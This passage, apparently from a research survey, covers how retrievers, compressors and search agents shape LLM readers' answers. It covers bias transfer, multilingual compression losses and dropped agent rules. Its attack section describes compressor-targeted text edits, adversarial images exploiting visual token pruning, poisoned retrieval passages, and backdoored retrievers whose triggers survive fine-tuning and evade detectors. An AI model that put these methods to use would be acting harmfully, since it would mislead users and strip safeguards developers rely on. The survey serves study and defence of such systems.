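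$$R = sE + L + \varepsilon$$

Here *E* is the retriever's score, *R* is the score of the answers, *L* is the reader's score without documents, and ε covers everything else. The sensitivity *s* is 1 if the answers shift as much as the documents do, and 0 if they don't shift at all. In an invented example where ε is zero and the retriever's score is 0.8, a reader with *s* = 0.5 and *L* = −0.4 gives balanced answers (*R* = 0). If the reader had no lean of its own (*L* = 0), its answers would score 0.4.

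All six readers were highly sensitive to the retriever's gender bias. They were less sensitive to its political bias, and differed more from one another. The retriever score that would balance the political answers was 0.53 for Mistral, 0.04 for the largest Llama and −0.22 for the larger Gemma. So adjusting a retriever to offset one reader's bias can bias another reader's answers. Ordinary retrieval tests would barely detect the adjustment. The versions that balanced the gender answers scored 0.519 to 0.528 on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.526 for the original.

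*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) tested four readers with up to five documents each. Its gender questions offered a man and a woman from the same occupation, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for philosophy. GTE-base was again the retriever, and its top result was about a man in 90% of cases, a score of −0.80. It had scored only −0.25 on gender with Kim and colleagues' questions and documents. A retriever's bias depends partly on the collection it searches, so a single measurement won't hold for every use.

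Zhao and colleagues score a refusal to answer as zero, so a reader that refuses most questions looks balanced. Dividing each published score by the share of questions answered removes this effect.

| Reader | Questions answered without documents | Gender score with one document | Gender score with five documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | −0.80 | −0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | −0.79 | −0.90 |
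| Mistral 7B | 0% | −0.79 | −0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | −0.79 | −0.48 |

With one document, all four readers reproduced the retriever's bias almost exactly, partly because the prompt told them to answer from the context. With five documents, they diverged. Gemma's published score improved from −0.67 to −0.42, but only because it refused to answer more than half the questions, and its bias grew on those it did answer.

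Retrieval also made two of the readers answer far more often. Mistral refused every gender question without documents but fewer than 1% when given one document, so the retriever's bias shaped answers that Mistral would not otherwise have given. Document order also mattered, and its effect varied by reader. On political questions, the first documents had the most influence on Llama and Gemma, while all the documents influenced Qwen more evenly.

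Retrieved text can reduce bias. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) compared readers on standard tests of stereotyping with and without retrieved text, and found less bias with it. However, balanced retrieval does not guarantee a balanced answer. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), every reader received one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article. A short answer has room for only some of their facts, so the reader's selection determines which article's framing appears in the answer.

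### Compression outside English

Most text compressors learned from English examples what to delete. *Lost in Compression* (Lukauskas, 2026) measured the effect across ten languages and eleven reader models, using about 258,000 model calls. The main test used 300 reading-comprehension questions about passages with the same content in every language.

Readers could answer many of these multiple-choice questions without the passage. Lukauskas therefore calculates the share of the passage's benefit that survives compression:

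$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy with compressed passage} - \text{accuracy with none}}{\text{accuracy with full passage} - \text{accuracy with none}}$$

In Lithuanian, GPT-5.4 mini scored 66.7% with no passage and 94.0% with the full passage. It scored 69.3% when LLMLingua-2, the compressor by Pan and colleagues, had cut the passage to about a third of its length. The compressed passage therefore gave only about 10% of the full passage's benefit. The table gives this percentage for two readers and three target lengths.

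| Language | GPT-5.4 mini: 75% kept | 50% kept | 33% kept | Claude Haiku 4.5: 75% kept | 50% kept | 33% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88 | 74 | 57 | 95 | 82 | 62 |
| Polish | 91 | 58 | 41 | 84 | 54 | 18 |
| Lithuanian | 82 | 39 | 10 | 82 | 51 | 24 |
| Arabic | 81 | 52 | 16 | 88 | 69 | 29 |
| Hindi | 77 | 42 | 33 | 92 | 70 | 53 |
| Chinese | 62 | 20 | −3 | 73 | 46 | 26 |

Light compression did limited harm in most languages, but compressing to a third of the original length removed most of the benefit outside English. With the same deletions, Claude lost more than GPT in Polish and less in Hindi.

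A developer who compared compressors only in English could choose the wrong one for other languages. When GPT-5.4 mini received a third of the text, LLMLingua-2 beat a simple method that selects sentences by word frequency by 14 points in English, but the simple method scored higher in Estonian, Lithuanian and Chinese.

When LLMLingua-2 cut passages to half their length, all eleven readers kept a smaller share of the benefit in the other nine languages than in English. The average gap was 26 to 40 percentage points, smallest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and largest for Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7 Plus. GPT-5.6 Luna did no better than the older GPT-5.4 mini.

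Every reader lost the most points on Chinese. The four readers from Chinese developers had the largest losses, 70 to 82 points compared with 37 for Claude, so extensive training on Chinese did not prevent these losses. Lukauskas tested nine of the readers on only 150 questions, so their exact order is uncertain.

Training data again seems to be the cause. The model inside LLMLingua-2 was pretrained on many languages, but its training examples for compression all came from English meeting transcripts. XProvence, a sentence selector, was trained on examples in 16 languages, and its first version showed no gap between English and the other languages with GPT-5.4 mini. This held even for Polish, Ukrainian and the three Baltic-state languages, which were not among the 16. XProvence succeeded partly by deleting less text in some languages, since at its stricter setting it kept 83% of the Hindi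 text and 67% of the Chinese but 47% of the English. It also used the question to choose what to keep, which LLMLingua-2 did not.

The second version of XProvence was trained on translated data, and at the stricter setting it returned nothing for 92% of the Chinese passages, without an error message. GPT-5.4 mini then scored 64.3% in Chinese, about the same as with no passage. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23.7%, less than half its score with no passage. Claude probably did worse because it often declines to answer when the text is damaged or missing, and Lukauskas counts refusals as wrong, although some users would prefer a refusal to a guess.

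Shortening the input did little harm on some tasks. Cutting legal documents to a third of their length made almost no difference to how well GPT-5.4 mini sorted them by topic in six languages, because the title alone was enough to identify the topic.

### Rules missing from an agent's instructions

An agent's standing instructions describe its tools, the rules it must follow and the format of its actions. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) reports that widely used agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compress their context. In *Control Under Compression*, Hou and Yang (2026) measured the effects of shortening the standing instructions, using three Qwen readers and 15,525 runs.

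The experiment used nine sets of instructions, written for jobs such as handling refunds, delegating access and restocking a warehouse. Each set was shortened by several methods, and the tools were left unchanged. A simulated environment checked both the result and whether the run followed the rules, so a correct result reached through a forbidden action counted as a failure. With the full instructions, 93.8% of runs succeeded. The table gives the success rate for each target length.

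| Method | 75% kept | 50% kept | 35% kept | 25% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep whole sections by fixed priority | 92.4 | 67.9 | 47.0 | 20.4 | 11.7 |
| Rewrite with a language model | 92.7 | 37.8 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| Keep rules together with those they depend on | 80.4 | 49.5 | 39.0 | 21.2 | 2.4 |
| Cut off the end | 55.4 | 22.1 | 16.6 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| LLMLingua | not tested | 10.0 | not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |

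Removing a quarter of the text with a suitable method did little harm. When more was removed, the choice of what to keep mattered more than the length. At the 35% target, the section method and the rewriting method both produced about 503 tokens, but the section method succeeded more than twice as often.

LLMLingua, a predecessor of LLMLingua-2 that deletes words a small model can easily predict, did worst. None of its 27 shortened versions kept every required name, such as tool names. An agent has to write those names exactly, so a missing fragment can make a call fail. A question-answering test could easily miss this weakness, because a reader can often answer from damaged text if the main facts survive.

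Of the 9,992 failed runs, 80% failed while using a tool and 20% failed because the reader's output did not fit the required format. A missing tool name produces a visible error, but an agent that never received the limit on refunds might issue the refund. Hou and Yang warn that compression can weaken such safeguards silently.

The three readers had similar success rates at the 35% target, ranging from 44.9% to 50.7% with the section method and from 19.1% to 20.9% with rewriting. All three are Qwen models, so this is weak evidence about other model families. The instructions made a much larger difference than the choice of reader. Keeping rules with their dependencies beat rewriting by 84 points on the incident triage job but lost to it by 23 points on access delegation.

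### Can a stronger reader correct the input?

Size alone did not make readers resistant to these problems. The largest Llama followed the retriever's political lean more closely than the smallest did, and Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following instructions and any text supplied with them. A more capable model might still recognize a one-sided source or fill in a gap. The larger Gemma's steady political answers suggest that this is possible when the slant is visible in the text.

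Deleted text is a harder problem, because the reader model can only discount text it receives. *Relevant but Incomplete* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the songwriter Tim DuBois. The compressor kept a sentence about DuBois and another placing Southwest City in McDonald County, but dropped the fact that DuBois was born in Southwest City. The compressed text still contained the answer, but nothing connected it to the question.

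MuSiQue is a set of questions that each require several linked facts. Hu and colleagues collected 102 of these questions for which a compressor called Beaver had removed a needed paragraph. They compared each reader's accuracy on the compressed text with its accuracy when the text included all the needed paragraphs.

| Reader | Compressed text | With all needed paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7 | 47.1 |
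| GLM-5.2 (95 questions) | 69.5 | 93.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 86.3 |

GPT-5.5 lost 8.8 points, GLM-5.2 lost 24.2 and the small Qwen model lost 32.4. GPT-5.5, the strongest reader, therefore made up for much of the missing text, but not all of it. On 184 HotpotQA questions, GPT-5.5 scored 91.3% either way, but Beaver had separated the linked facts in only about a third of them, so fewer questions could show a loss.

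GPT-5.5 probably recalled many of the missing facts from its training, because these questions are about public knowledge. It could not recall the terms of a private contract or a company's own refund rules, so tests on public facts may understate the damage when the deleted text comes from such documents. A reader that can search again could recover deleted text if it detects that something is missing.

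Retrievers also leave text out. The model reading the retrieved passages might learn to give less weight to machine-written ones, but it cannot use a human-written passage that the retriever ranked too low to include.

Changing the compressor can recover text that a better reader cannot. Hu and colleagues ran six compressors on the same 184 questions, and each separated linked facts in 32% to 60% of them. Only 5.4% of the questions lost a link under all six, so each compressor broke links that another kept.

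## Do attacks and backdoors aimed at a component work whatever model it feeds?

An attack on a component can mislead reader models the attacker has never had access to. In published tests, such attacks usually worked to some degree with every reader, but success rates varied widely. Some attacks also worked on several components, though not equally well. No study has shown that a component became vulnerable because of the source model that trained it.

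An attack can transfer in three ways. An altered input that fools one component may mislead several readers. The same input may also fool several components. An attacker may also plant a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, in a component's weights, so that everyone who downloads a copy receives it. Evidence for one kind of transfer is not evidence for the others. For example, an edited web page that fools one compressor may mislead six readers but have no effect on a different compressor.

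### Edits that make a compressor delete the wrong words

*CompressionAttack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who can edit material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a tool's description, but cannot access the reader's weights. The attacker makes small changes to spelling or wording that alter which words the compressor keeps, so the reader receives a description with important facts missing. The changes contain no instructions for the reader.

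The main tests used LLMLingua and Selective Context, two text compressors that delete predictable words. In one task, the reader chose the best of five products from their descriptions. In the other, it answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for one version of the attack on LLMLingua.

| Reader | Switched to the attacker's product | Abandoned its first choice | Answered wrongly |
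|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 84 | 96 | 78 |
| Mistral 7B | 81 | 96 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 96 | 62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 95 | 60 |
| Qwen3 14B | 61 | 94 | 45 |
| Qwen3 32B | 59 | 94 | 41 |

The attack worked with all six readers. The middle column is the easiest test for the attacker, because a reader choosing at random among five products would switch away from its first choice 80% of the time. The readers differed more on the harder test of getting them to pick one particular product.

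Liu and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models resist the attack better, but in their results model family seems to matter more than size. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters hardly helped Llama on the questions, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did much better than either Llama model. Qwen may have recalled more of the Wikipedia facts or guessed better from damaged text. With unedited passages, Llama 3.1 8B answered 13% of the questions wrongly after compression, so the edits caused most of its errors under attack. Liu and colleagues give no such baseline for the other models.

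The attack also worked in demonstrations with stronger readers. Edits to a tool's description changed which tool GPT-5 chose in two coding assistants, Cursor and Cline, and similar edits changed DeepSeek-R1's choice of a stock and of a presidential candidate. Each demonstration is a single example with no success rate, and the researchers attached the compressor to Cursor themselves.

They also attacked two vector compressors, ICAE and AutoCompressors, this time with access to the compressors' weights. The attacks led to wrong answers in 73% to 98% of cases, although 37% of the answers with AutoCompressors were already wrong without an attack. Each vector compressor ran only with the model it was built on, so these results show nothing about transfer to other readers. (The paper's introduction credits this attack with the results across readers, but its tables give them for the text compressors.)

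### A length limit shared with untrusted text

The same group later revised the work as *When Compression Becomes an Attack Surface*. In this version, the attacker develops the edits on substitute compressors and readers, then uses them on the real system. The attack succeeded 71% of the time on average across three tasks and six compressors, versus 21% for the best rival attack. This is better evidence that edits can transfer between components, but the average does not show which compressors resisted the attack.

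The revision traces the weakness to a length limit that trusted and untrusted text share. If an edited web page takes up more of the compressed text, the compressor has to delete more of the other text, possibly including a safety rule in the developer's instructions. Hou and Yang found that compression can drop such rules by accident, and this attack lets an outsider cause the loss deliberately. A developer could protect the rules by leaving the instructions uncompressed, but the compressor could still delete evidence from the rest of the input.

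Existing defences did little against the original attacks. A check for unusual wording and a GPT-5 prompt asking whether a text seemed natural and coherent each detected at most 17% of the edited texts. Most detection rates were below 10%. Two models trained to resist injected commands did no better, because the edited text contains no command. A later HKUST research project, *Defense on the Confused Deputy Attack on context compressor of LLM Agent*, starts from the lack of practical defences.

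### One altered image, several compressors

A model that accepts images divides each picture into patches, and an image encoder turns each patch into a vector called a visual token. A large picture can produce thousands of these tokens, so many systems keep only the ones that a compressor ranks highest. Many of these compressors are fixed rules, often based on attention, that need no training, so their weaknesses cannot come from training against a source model. The experiments still show how an attack can transfer from one compressor to another.

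Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, altered images so that a model would fail only when a compressor was running. They measured the effect by comparing the share of normal accuracy that the model kept with and without compression:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{A_{\text{attacked, all tokens}}}{A_{\text{clean, all tokens}}} - \frac{A_{\text{attacked, compressed}}}{A_{\text{clean, compressed}}}$$

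Here *A* is accuracy. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object appears in a picture, LLaVA retained 94% of its normal accuracy on the altered images when it used every token. It retained 41% when a compressor called FastV kept a fifth of the tokens, a gap of 53 points. When the attacker had full access to the model and the compression settings, the average gap was 47.6 points.

The gap averaged 30.0 points when the attacker developed the images on one model and used them on another. How closely the models were related made little difference. Averaged over the settings in the paper's main transfer table, the gap was about 30 points from LLaVA to its successor LLaVA-NeXT, and about 28 points between LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL in either direction.

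Qwen2.5-VL has a different image encoder from LLaVA, so a shared encoder cannot explain that transfer. It more likely comes from the common practice of ranking tokens by attention. The transferable attack was also cruder than the original. It added a border that made up about 30% of the image's patches, and it lowered accuracy by 11% to 19% even without compression.

Two studies from September 2026 tested transfer between compressors more directly. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered each image once, using only the image encoder, then tested the altered image with four compressors at four lengths. They counted only questions that LLaVA had originally answered correctly both with and without compression. With the altered images, LLaVA got an average of 20.4% of these questions wrong with compression but right without it. The attack succeeded 6.9% of the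 time when LLaVA used every token.

Stronger compression made the attack more effective. On POPE, the rate of compression-only failures rose from 7.6% to 27.0% when the compressor VisionZip kept 32 tokens instead of 192, and from 5.9% to 22.2% with another compressor, VisPruner. In a separate test, Li and colleagues exchanged 7.5% of the kept tokens for discarded ones in a set of these failures. Using the correct answer to choose the tokens repaired 42% of the failures, while random exchanges repaired 17%. This suggests that the choice of tokens, as well as the damage to the image, was a cause of many failures.

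The second study, *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also used only the image encoder. With all tokens, LLaVA kept 96.3% of its accuracy, but under compression it failed on 22.1% of the questions it could otherwise answer. On questions about text in pictures, with 192 tokens kept, the altered images lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points with three compressors and by 24 points with the fourth, PruMerge. They lowered it by 5 points without any compression, so only PruMerge added much harm at this length.

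In both studies, every compressor worked on tokens from the same image encoder, which probably explains why one altered image could affect them all. Trained text components might similarly share weaknesses if they started from the same base model, but these experiments do not test that.

An attack is easier to detect if it also breaks the uncompressed model. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* describes such an attack, which needs no knowledge of the compressor. In tests by Li and colleagues, it succeeded 39% to 71% of the time when the model kept all visual tokens, so ordinary testing without compression would probably have revealed the vulnerability.

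### Poisoned documents and different retrievers

An attacker who can add documents to a collection can, without modifying the retriever, write passages that rank highly for certain questions and lead the reader model to a false answer. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) traces this line of attack back to 2023 and includes PoisonedRAG, a well-known example. A poisoned passage succeeds only if the retriever selects it and it then influences the reader's answer.

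*Divide and Doubt* (2026) tested how the choice of retriever affects the attack by giving the same poisoned passages to three retrievers. Each question had five poisoned passages, and the reader received the top five results. On average, 85.9% of the poisoned passages reached the reader with Contriever, 81.1% with ANCE and 42.6% with DPR. The attack also produced fewer false answers with DPR. A developer who tested the attack only on DPR would underestimate the risk of switching to Contriever.

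Defences changed the results even more. On Natural Questions, an attack called Paradox succeeded 39% of the time against an undefended system and between 4% and 34% of the time against eight defences. Another attack, CorpusPoisoning, never succeeded more than 2% of the time in the same comparison, with or without a defence. A success rate measured with one combination of attack, retriever, defence and reader may therefore not hold if any of them changes.

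### A backdoor in a shared retriever

A retriever's supplier can attack without access to the user's documents or reader. Developers often download a retriever and use it to index their own collection. If the supplier has planted a backdoor, the retriever works normally until a query contains a certain feature, called a trigger, and then returns the results the supplier wants.

Several backdoors from 2024 and 2025 directed the retriever to passages the attacker had added to the collection. Xu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can also work with a collection the attacker cannot change. They planted backdoors in two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, and tested them with a search agent. One backdoor made the retriever return an irrelevant existing document, about a cathedral, whenever the trigger was present. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which measure how closely the wording of the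 answers matches the reference answers.

| Question set and retriever | Original retriever | Backdoor inactive | Backdoor active |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 59.4 | 57.0 | 28.1 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 56.9 | 56.6 | 26.5 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 72.4 | 71.2 | 48.7 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 72.0 | 71.5 | 46.3 |

A buyer who tested only ordinary questions would notice little, since scores fell by at most 2.4 points while the backdoor was inactive. Once active, the backdoor put the chosen document in the top three results of every search round for at least 99.8% of questions. The agent ran about one more search round than usual but did not make up for the missing evidence.

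Another backdoor hid useful evidence and lowered F1 by 19 to 31 points. A third kept the agent searching and, at its strongest setting, made it run 78% to 88% more rounds, take 80% to 126% longer and give worse answers. A trigger can be an ordinary word, so a user can set off a backdoor without being part of the attack. On 90 unmodified questions that contained a trigger word, F1 was 14 to 35 points lower with the backdoored retrievers than with the originals.

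The backdoor also survived further training, so a developer who adapts a downloaded retriever may pass the backdoor on. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored E5 on 27,500 clean examples, in some runs after removing 30% of its weights. In the results they highlight, scores were still 29 to 30 points lower on triggered questions than on clean ones for HotpotQA, and 23 to 24 points lower for TriviaQA.

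A procedure meant to remove backdoors can help an attacker hide one. After a limited version of such a procedure, the backdoor worked almost as well as before, but detectors were worse at distinguishing triggered queries from clean ones. The score of one of the strongest detectors fell from 46.5 to 29.3, where 0 is chance and 50 is perfect separation, so it still performed well above chance.

The planted behaviour is part of the weights, so every exact copy contains it. It is less certain to have the same effect with another agent, because the main experiments used only one. In that system, the retriever received the user's original question with each new query, so the trigger was present throughout the search. An agent that sends only its own rewritten queries might accidentally remove the trigger. A reader that already has the answer might also ignore the bad results, which could explain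 why scores fell less on TriviaQA's quiz questions than on HotpotQA.

### When compression protects the reader

Compression can also remove an attack. *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses it against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. These prompts often surround a harmful request with distracting text. A compressor designed for security can strip away that text and reveal the request before the model responds. Ordinary compressors are designed only to save tokens, so not every compressor can be expected to offer this protection.

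Simpler compression can protect a reader if the harmful text comes late in the message. *ChannelGuard* (2026) analyses a rule that keeps only the first few sentences of a message. The rule removes a harmful instruction completely if it comes after the cut-off, but passes on at least its first sentence if it starts earlier, so an attacker who knows the rule can put the instruction first. In tests, the rule stopped every attack in the output of tools, where the harmful text came at the end, but only 41% to 77% of attacks in users' prompts, where it often came sooner.

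Image compression can also weaken attacks designed for uncompressed models. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, such an attack reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy to 20.5% with all tokens but only to 32.7% with FastV. The attacks designed with compression in mind did more damage when the model used compression. Li and colleagues developed a defence that makes the choice of tokens more stable. It suppressed most of their own attack until they adapted the attack to it. *Out of Sight* (2026) proposes that publishers exploit the vulnerability of image compression to protect their content from AI crawlers.

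### Did a source model cause any of these weaknesses?

Training against a source model isn't needed to explain most of the weaknesses above. LLMLingua and Selective Context rely on a small model's predictions and do not learn from the reader's answers. Many of the image compressors are not trained at all. Contriever and ANCE retrieve most of the poisoned passages, although neither normally learns from a reader's feedback, and the retriever backdoors were planted on purpose.

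To show that a source model caused a weakness, researchers would have to train several copies of one component from the same starting weights and data. Some copies would learn from source model A, some from source model B, and a control group from human labels alone. They would then run the same attacks on all the copies and compare their outputs, for example by checking whether a poisoned passage reached the top five. Testing the copies with several readers would show whether any difference in output also affected the readers' answers.

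Suppose a poisoned passage reached the top five in 60% of tests with the copies trained on A, but in only 30% with the copies trained on B and 30% with the control group. Training on A would be the likely cause of the extra 30 percentage points. If the rate were 60% in all three groups, the weakness would more likely come from the component's design, its starting weights or the shared data.

None of these studies made such a comparison. The backdoor that prolongs searches would be worth testing with several agents, because its training used records of when one agent stopped searching, and other agents may stop for different reasons. The unintelligible prompts that worked on several models suggest that source models may also share weaknesses. If so, copies trained on A and B could be equally vulnerable, and only a comparison with the control group would show that learning from a model had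 caused the vulnerability.

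## How widely are these components shared, and what do their suppliers disclose?

Companies now supply search and embedding models that can work with readers from several developers. Their published tests mostly measure usefulness, often with a single reader, and reveal little about bias or attacks. The table lists five recent components. Its last column names the readers for which the supplier published results for the whole system rather than search alone.

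| Component and supplier | Training signal | Readers in published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Context-1, Chroma | Search records from large models such as Kimi K2.5, then rewards for finding labelled documents | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| SWE-grep, Cognition | Rewards for finding labelled files and lines of code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| FastContext, Microsoft | Search records from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then rewards for finding the code that a known fix changed | GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 |
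| Embedding model, Cursor | An unnamed language model's rankings of what past agent sessions needed | Several, including Cursor's own Composer |
| Embedding model, GitHub Copilot | Correct code samples and near misses, some found by unnamed language models | Not named |

### A search agent that deletes its own results

Chroma (2026) built Context-1, a search agent with 20 billion parameters, from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The main model sends Context-1 a question, gets back a ranked list of documents, and then answers the question.

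Context-1 can search a collection by keywords and meaning, look for exact patterns, open a document, or delete passages it has already retrieved. Each search starts with 50 candidates, and a separate reranker picks the best that fit the available space. After every turn, the surrounding software reports how much space Context-1 has used, for example 14,203 of 32,768 tokens. When Context-1 is close to the limit, the software rejects every action except deletion, so Context-1 has to delete something or submit its list.

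Suppose Context-1 is asked where the scientists who shared a Nobel Prize with the discoverer of penicillin had worked. A first search might return a biography of Fleming and a long page on penicillin allergy. Context-1 can delete the allergy page and use the space to search for Fleming's co-winners, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain. The software leaves passages it has already returned out of later searches so that each one brings new text. This means a passage deleted by mistake won't turn up again in a search, although Context-1 could still reopen its document.

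Chroma first trained Context-1 to imitate complete search records from larger models. It kept some unsuccessful searches because they still contained well-formed queries and sensible deletions. Then, in reinforcement learning, Context-1 made eight attempts at each question. The reward was based on the final list of documents, with an extra point for a passage containing the answer. It also included credit for relevant documents that Context-1 found and later deleted. Without that credit, the agent could learn to run one or two broad searches and stop.

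Chroma used no reader in this training. It explains that a wrong answer could come from the reader's reasoning instead of the search, and that running a reader after every attempt would be slow and expensive. Context-1 has therefore learned nothing from a particular reader's answers, though it may have picked up search habits from Kimi K2.5 and the other models it imitated.

Training Context-1 raised the share of tasks in which its final list contained the answer from 54.1% to 79.8%, and the share of correct deletions from 82.4% to 94.1%. Chroma describes the model's search results as comparable to those of leading models, but this depends on the test. On BrowseComp-Plus, a single run of Context-1 scored 0.87, the same as Claude Opus 4.5. On Seal-0, a set of questions chosen because models kept failing them, it scored 0.32 and Opus scored 0.62. Merging the results of four runs raised Context-1's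 scores to 0.96 on BrowseComp-Plus and 0.52 on Seal-0.

In Chroma's one test with a reader, Opus 4.6 answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with and without documents from several search agents. The documents helped, but the choice of agent mattered less than it had in the search-only tests. A large difference in search scores may therefore make only a small difference to a reader's answers, and Chroma's results don't show how other readers would do.

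Chroma released the model's weights, so outside researchers can run the missing tests. It also discloses a limitation that would affect any reader model. Every training task has one specific answer, so none requires finding all the documents that meet some condition or tests whether the agent can recognize that no answer exists.

### Opposite assumptions about the reader

Cognition trained SWE-grep and a smaller version, SWE-grep-mini, to find code for the agents in its own products. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that, like Chroma's, doesn't use a reader model's answers. But the two companies made opposite assumptions about what a reader model can handle.

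Both rewards combine precision *P*, the share of returned items that are relevant, with recall *R*, the share of relevant items that the component returned. If recall counts *w* times as much as precision, the score is

$$F = \frac{(1+w)\,P R}{wP + R}$$

Chroma started training with *w* at 16 and lowered it towards 4, while Cognition used 0.25. In an invented example, a broad search has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.9, and a narrow search has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.4. With Chroma's initial weight, the broad search scores 0.84 and the narrow one 0.41. With Cognition's weight, the broad search scores 0.45 and the narrow one 0.72.

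Chroma reasons that a reader can ignore an irrelevant document but cannot recover one it never received. Pan and colleagues found that irrelevant code harmed the main agent more than missing code did, because the agent could usually find the rest with a few more searches. Each supplier's choice suits the reader it had in mind. Cognition designed its reward on the assumption that the reader can search for missing code. If a developer connected a component like SWE-grep to a reader with no search tool, that reader could not recover what the component left out.

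SWE-grep works in at most four turns, running up to eight searches or file reads at once, and gives its answer in the last turn. It returns file names and line numbers. Pan and colleagues decided against summaries, partly because a small, fast model might draw a wrong conclusion and mislead the larger model it searches for. The labelled examples came from Cognition's hardest bug reports and internal tests. SWE-grep-mini learned from SWE-grep before its own reinforcement learning, so it could have inherited SWE-grep's quirks.

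With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main model, an agent completed as many difficult coding tasks with SWE-grep as without it, in much less time. Pan and colleagues report no comparable test with another main model. They planned to use the same search models in several other Cognition products, including one that suggests code as the user types, a task that needs different context from fixing a bug.

### FastContext with three main models

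FastContext is the only one of the five whose supplier published detailed results with several named readers. In *FastContext*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to explore a code repository and return the relevant files and line numbers. They first trained the models on 2,954 examples made from Claude Sonnet 4.6's explorations. About a third showed only the opening searches, a third whole explorations, and a third how to pick the final lines.

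They then trained the 4-billion-parameter explorer on 400 programming tasks with known fixes. Writing *F*₁ for the score above with *w* = 1, the reward was

$$R = F_1(\text{files}) + F_1(\text{lines}) + r_{\text{parallel}} - r_{\text{format}}$$

The first two terms compare the explorer's choices with the files and lines that the programmer's fix changed. The third is a small bonus for running several searches at once, and the last is a penalty for badly formed or overlong output. The first two terms therefore give no credit for choosing code that the fix left unchanged, even if a reader would need it to understand the problem.

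The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on two sets of programming problems. In the "own explorer" columns, a separate run of the main model does the exploring.

| Main model | Multilingual: no explorer | Multilingual: own explorer | Multilingual: trained 4B explorer | Pro: no explorer | Pro: own explorer | Pro: trained 4B explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7 | 73.3 | 74.7 | 46.0 | 51.5 | 48.5 |
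| GLM-5.1 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 17.5 | 18.0 | 22.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 33.5 |

The trained explorer helped all three models, none of which had supplied its training signal. It also slightly raised their scores on a third test, which asks questions about code. The individual gains are small. GLM's five-point gain on SWE-bench Pro amounts to ten tasks out of 200, and the 2.5-point gain for each of the other models amounts to five. But scores rose in all nine combinations of model and test.

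The paper's headline figures, a gain of up to 5.5 points and a saving of up to 60% of the main model's tokens, come from GPT-5.4 exploring for itself. That explorer had no special training, so the figures reflect the benefit of moving the search out of the main conversation. The best figures for a trained explorer are 5.0 points and 50.7%. The token counts exclude the explorer's own tokens, although a small model's tokens cost much less.

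One trained explorer, the 4-billion-parameter version without reinforcement learning, lowered Kimi's score on the multilingual tasks by one point, while adding 1.6 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.0 for GLM. Zhang and colleagues did not test the main models with an untrained 4-billion-parameter explorer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training. In a search-only test, training raised the explorer's *F*₁ score for files from 62.6 to 71.5 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues leave smaller main models and other agent software to future work.

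### Cursor's embedding model and its retirement

Cursor, which makes a code editor built around AI agents, trained an embedding model on records of its agents' past sessions. In these sessions, an agent typically runs several searches and opens several files before finding the right code. According to ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025), a language model reviewed each record and ranked content by how much it would have helped at each step. Cursor then trained the embedding model to align its similarity scores with these rankings.

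The component could therefore pick up quirks from the model that did the ranking and from the agents in the records. ZenML warns that training on records of early agents might reinforce those agents' bad habits, and that the records would change as the agents improved.

Cursor announced the results on 6 November 2025. It tested each main model on questions about code, once with ordinary search tools such as grep, which finds exact text, and once with those tools plus semantic search, which uses the embedding model to find code by meaning. Adding semantic search raised accuracy by 12.5% on average, and by 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the main model. The test did not include an off-the-shelf embedding model, so it does not show how much of the gain came from semantic search itself and how much from Cursor's training.

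According to the talk notes in *RAG is dead, right??* (Rogut, 2026), the gains are relative. If a model had answered 60% of the questions correctly, the average gain would take it to 67.5%. A rise of six points is a 15% gain for a model that starts at 40% but only 7.5% for one that starts at 80%, so part of the variation between models may come from their starting scores, which Cursor did not give.

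Rogut, whose employer supplies Cursor's vector database, reports the largest gain for Composer, Cursor's own model. Cursor may have trained Composer to use the search tool well, which it could not do for models from other companies.

The effects in ordinary use were smaller, partly because many requests need no search. With semantic search, the share of the agent's code that users kept rose by 0.3%, and by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files. Users without it made 2.2% more follow-up requests that showed dissatisfaction.

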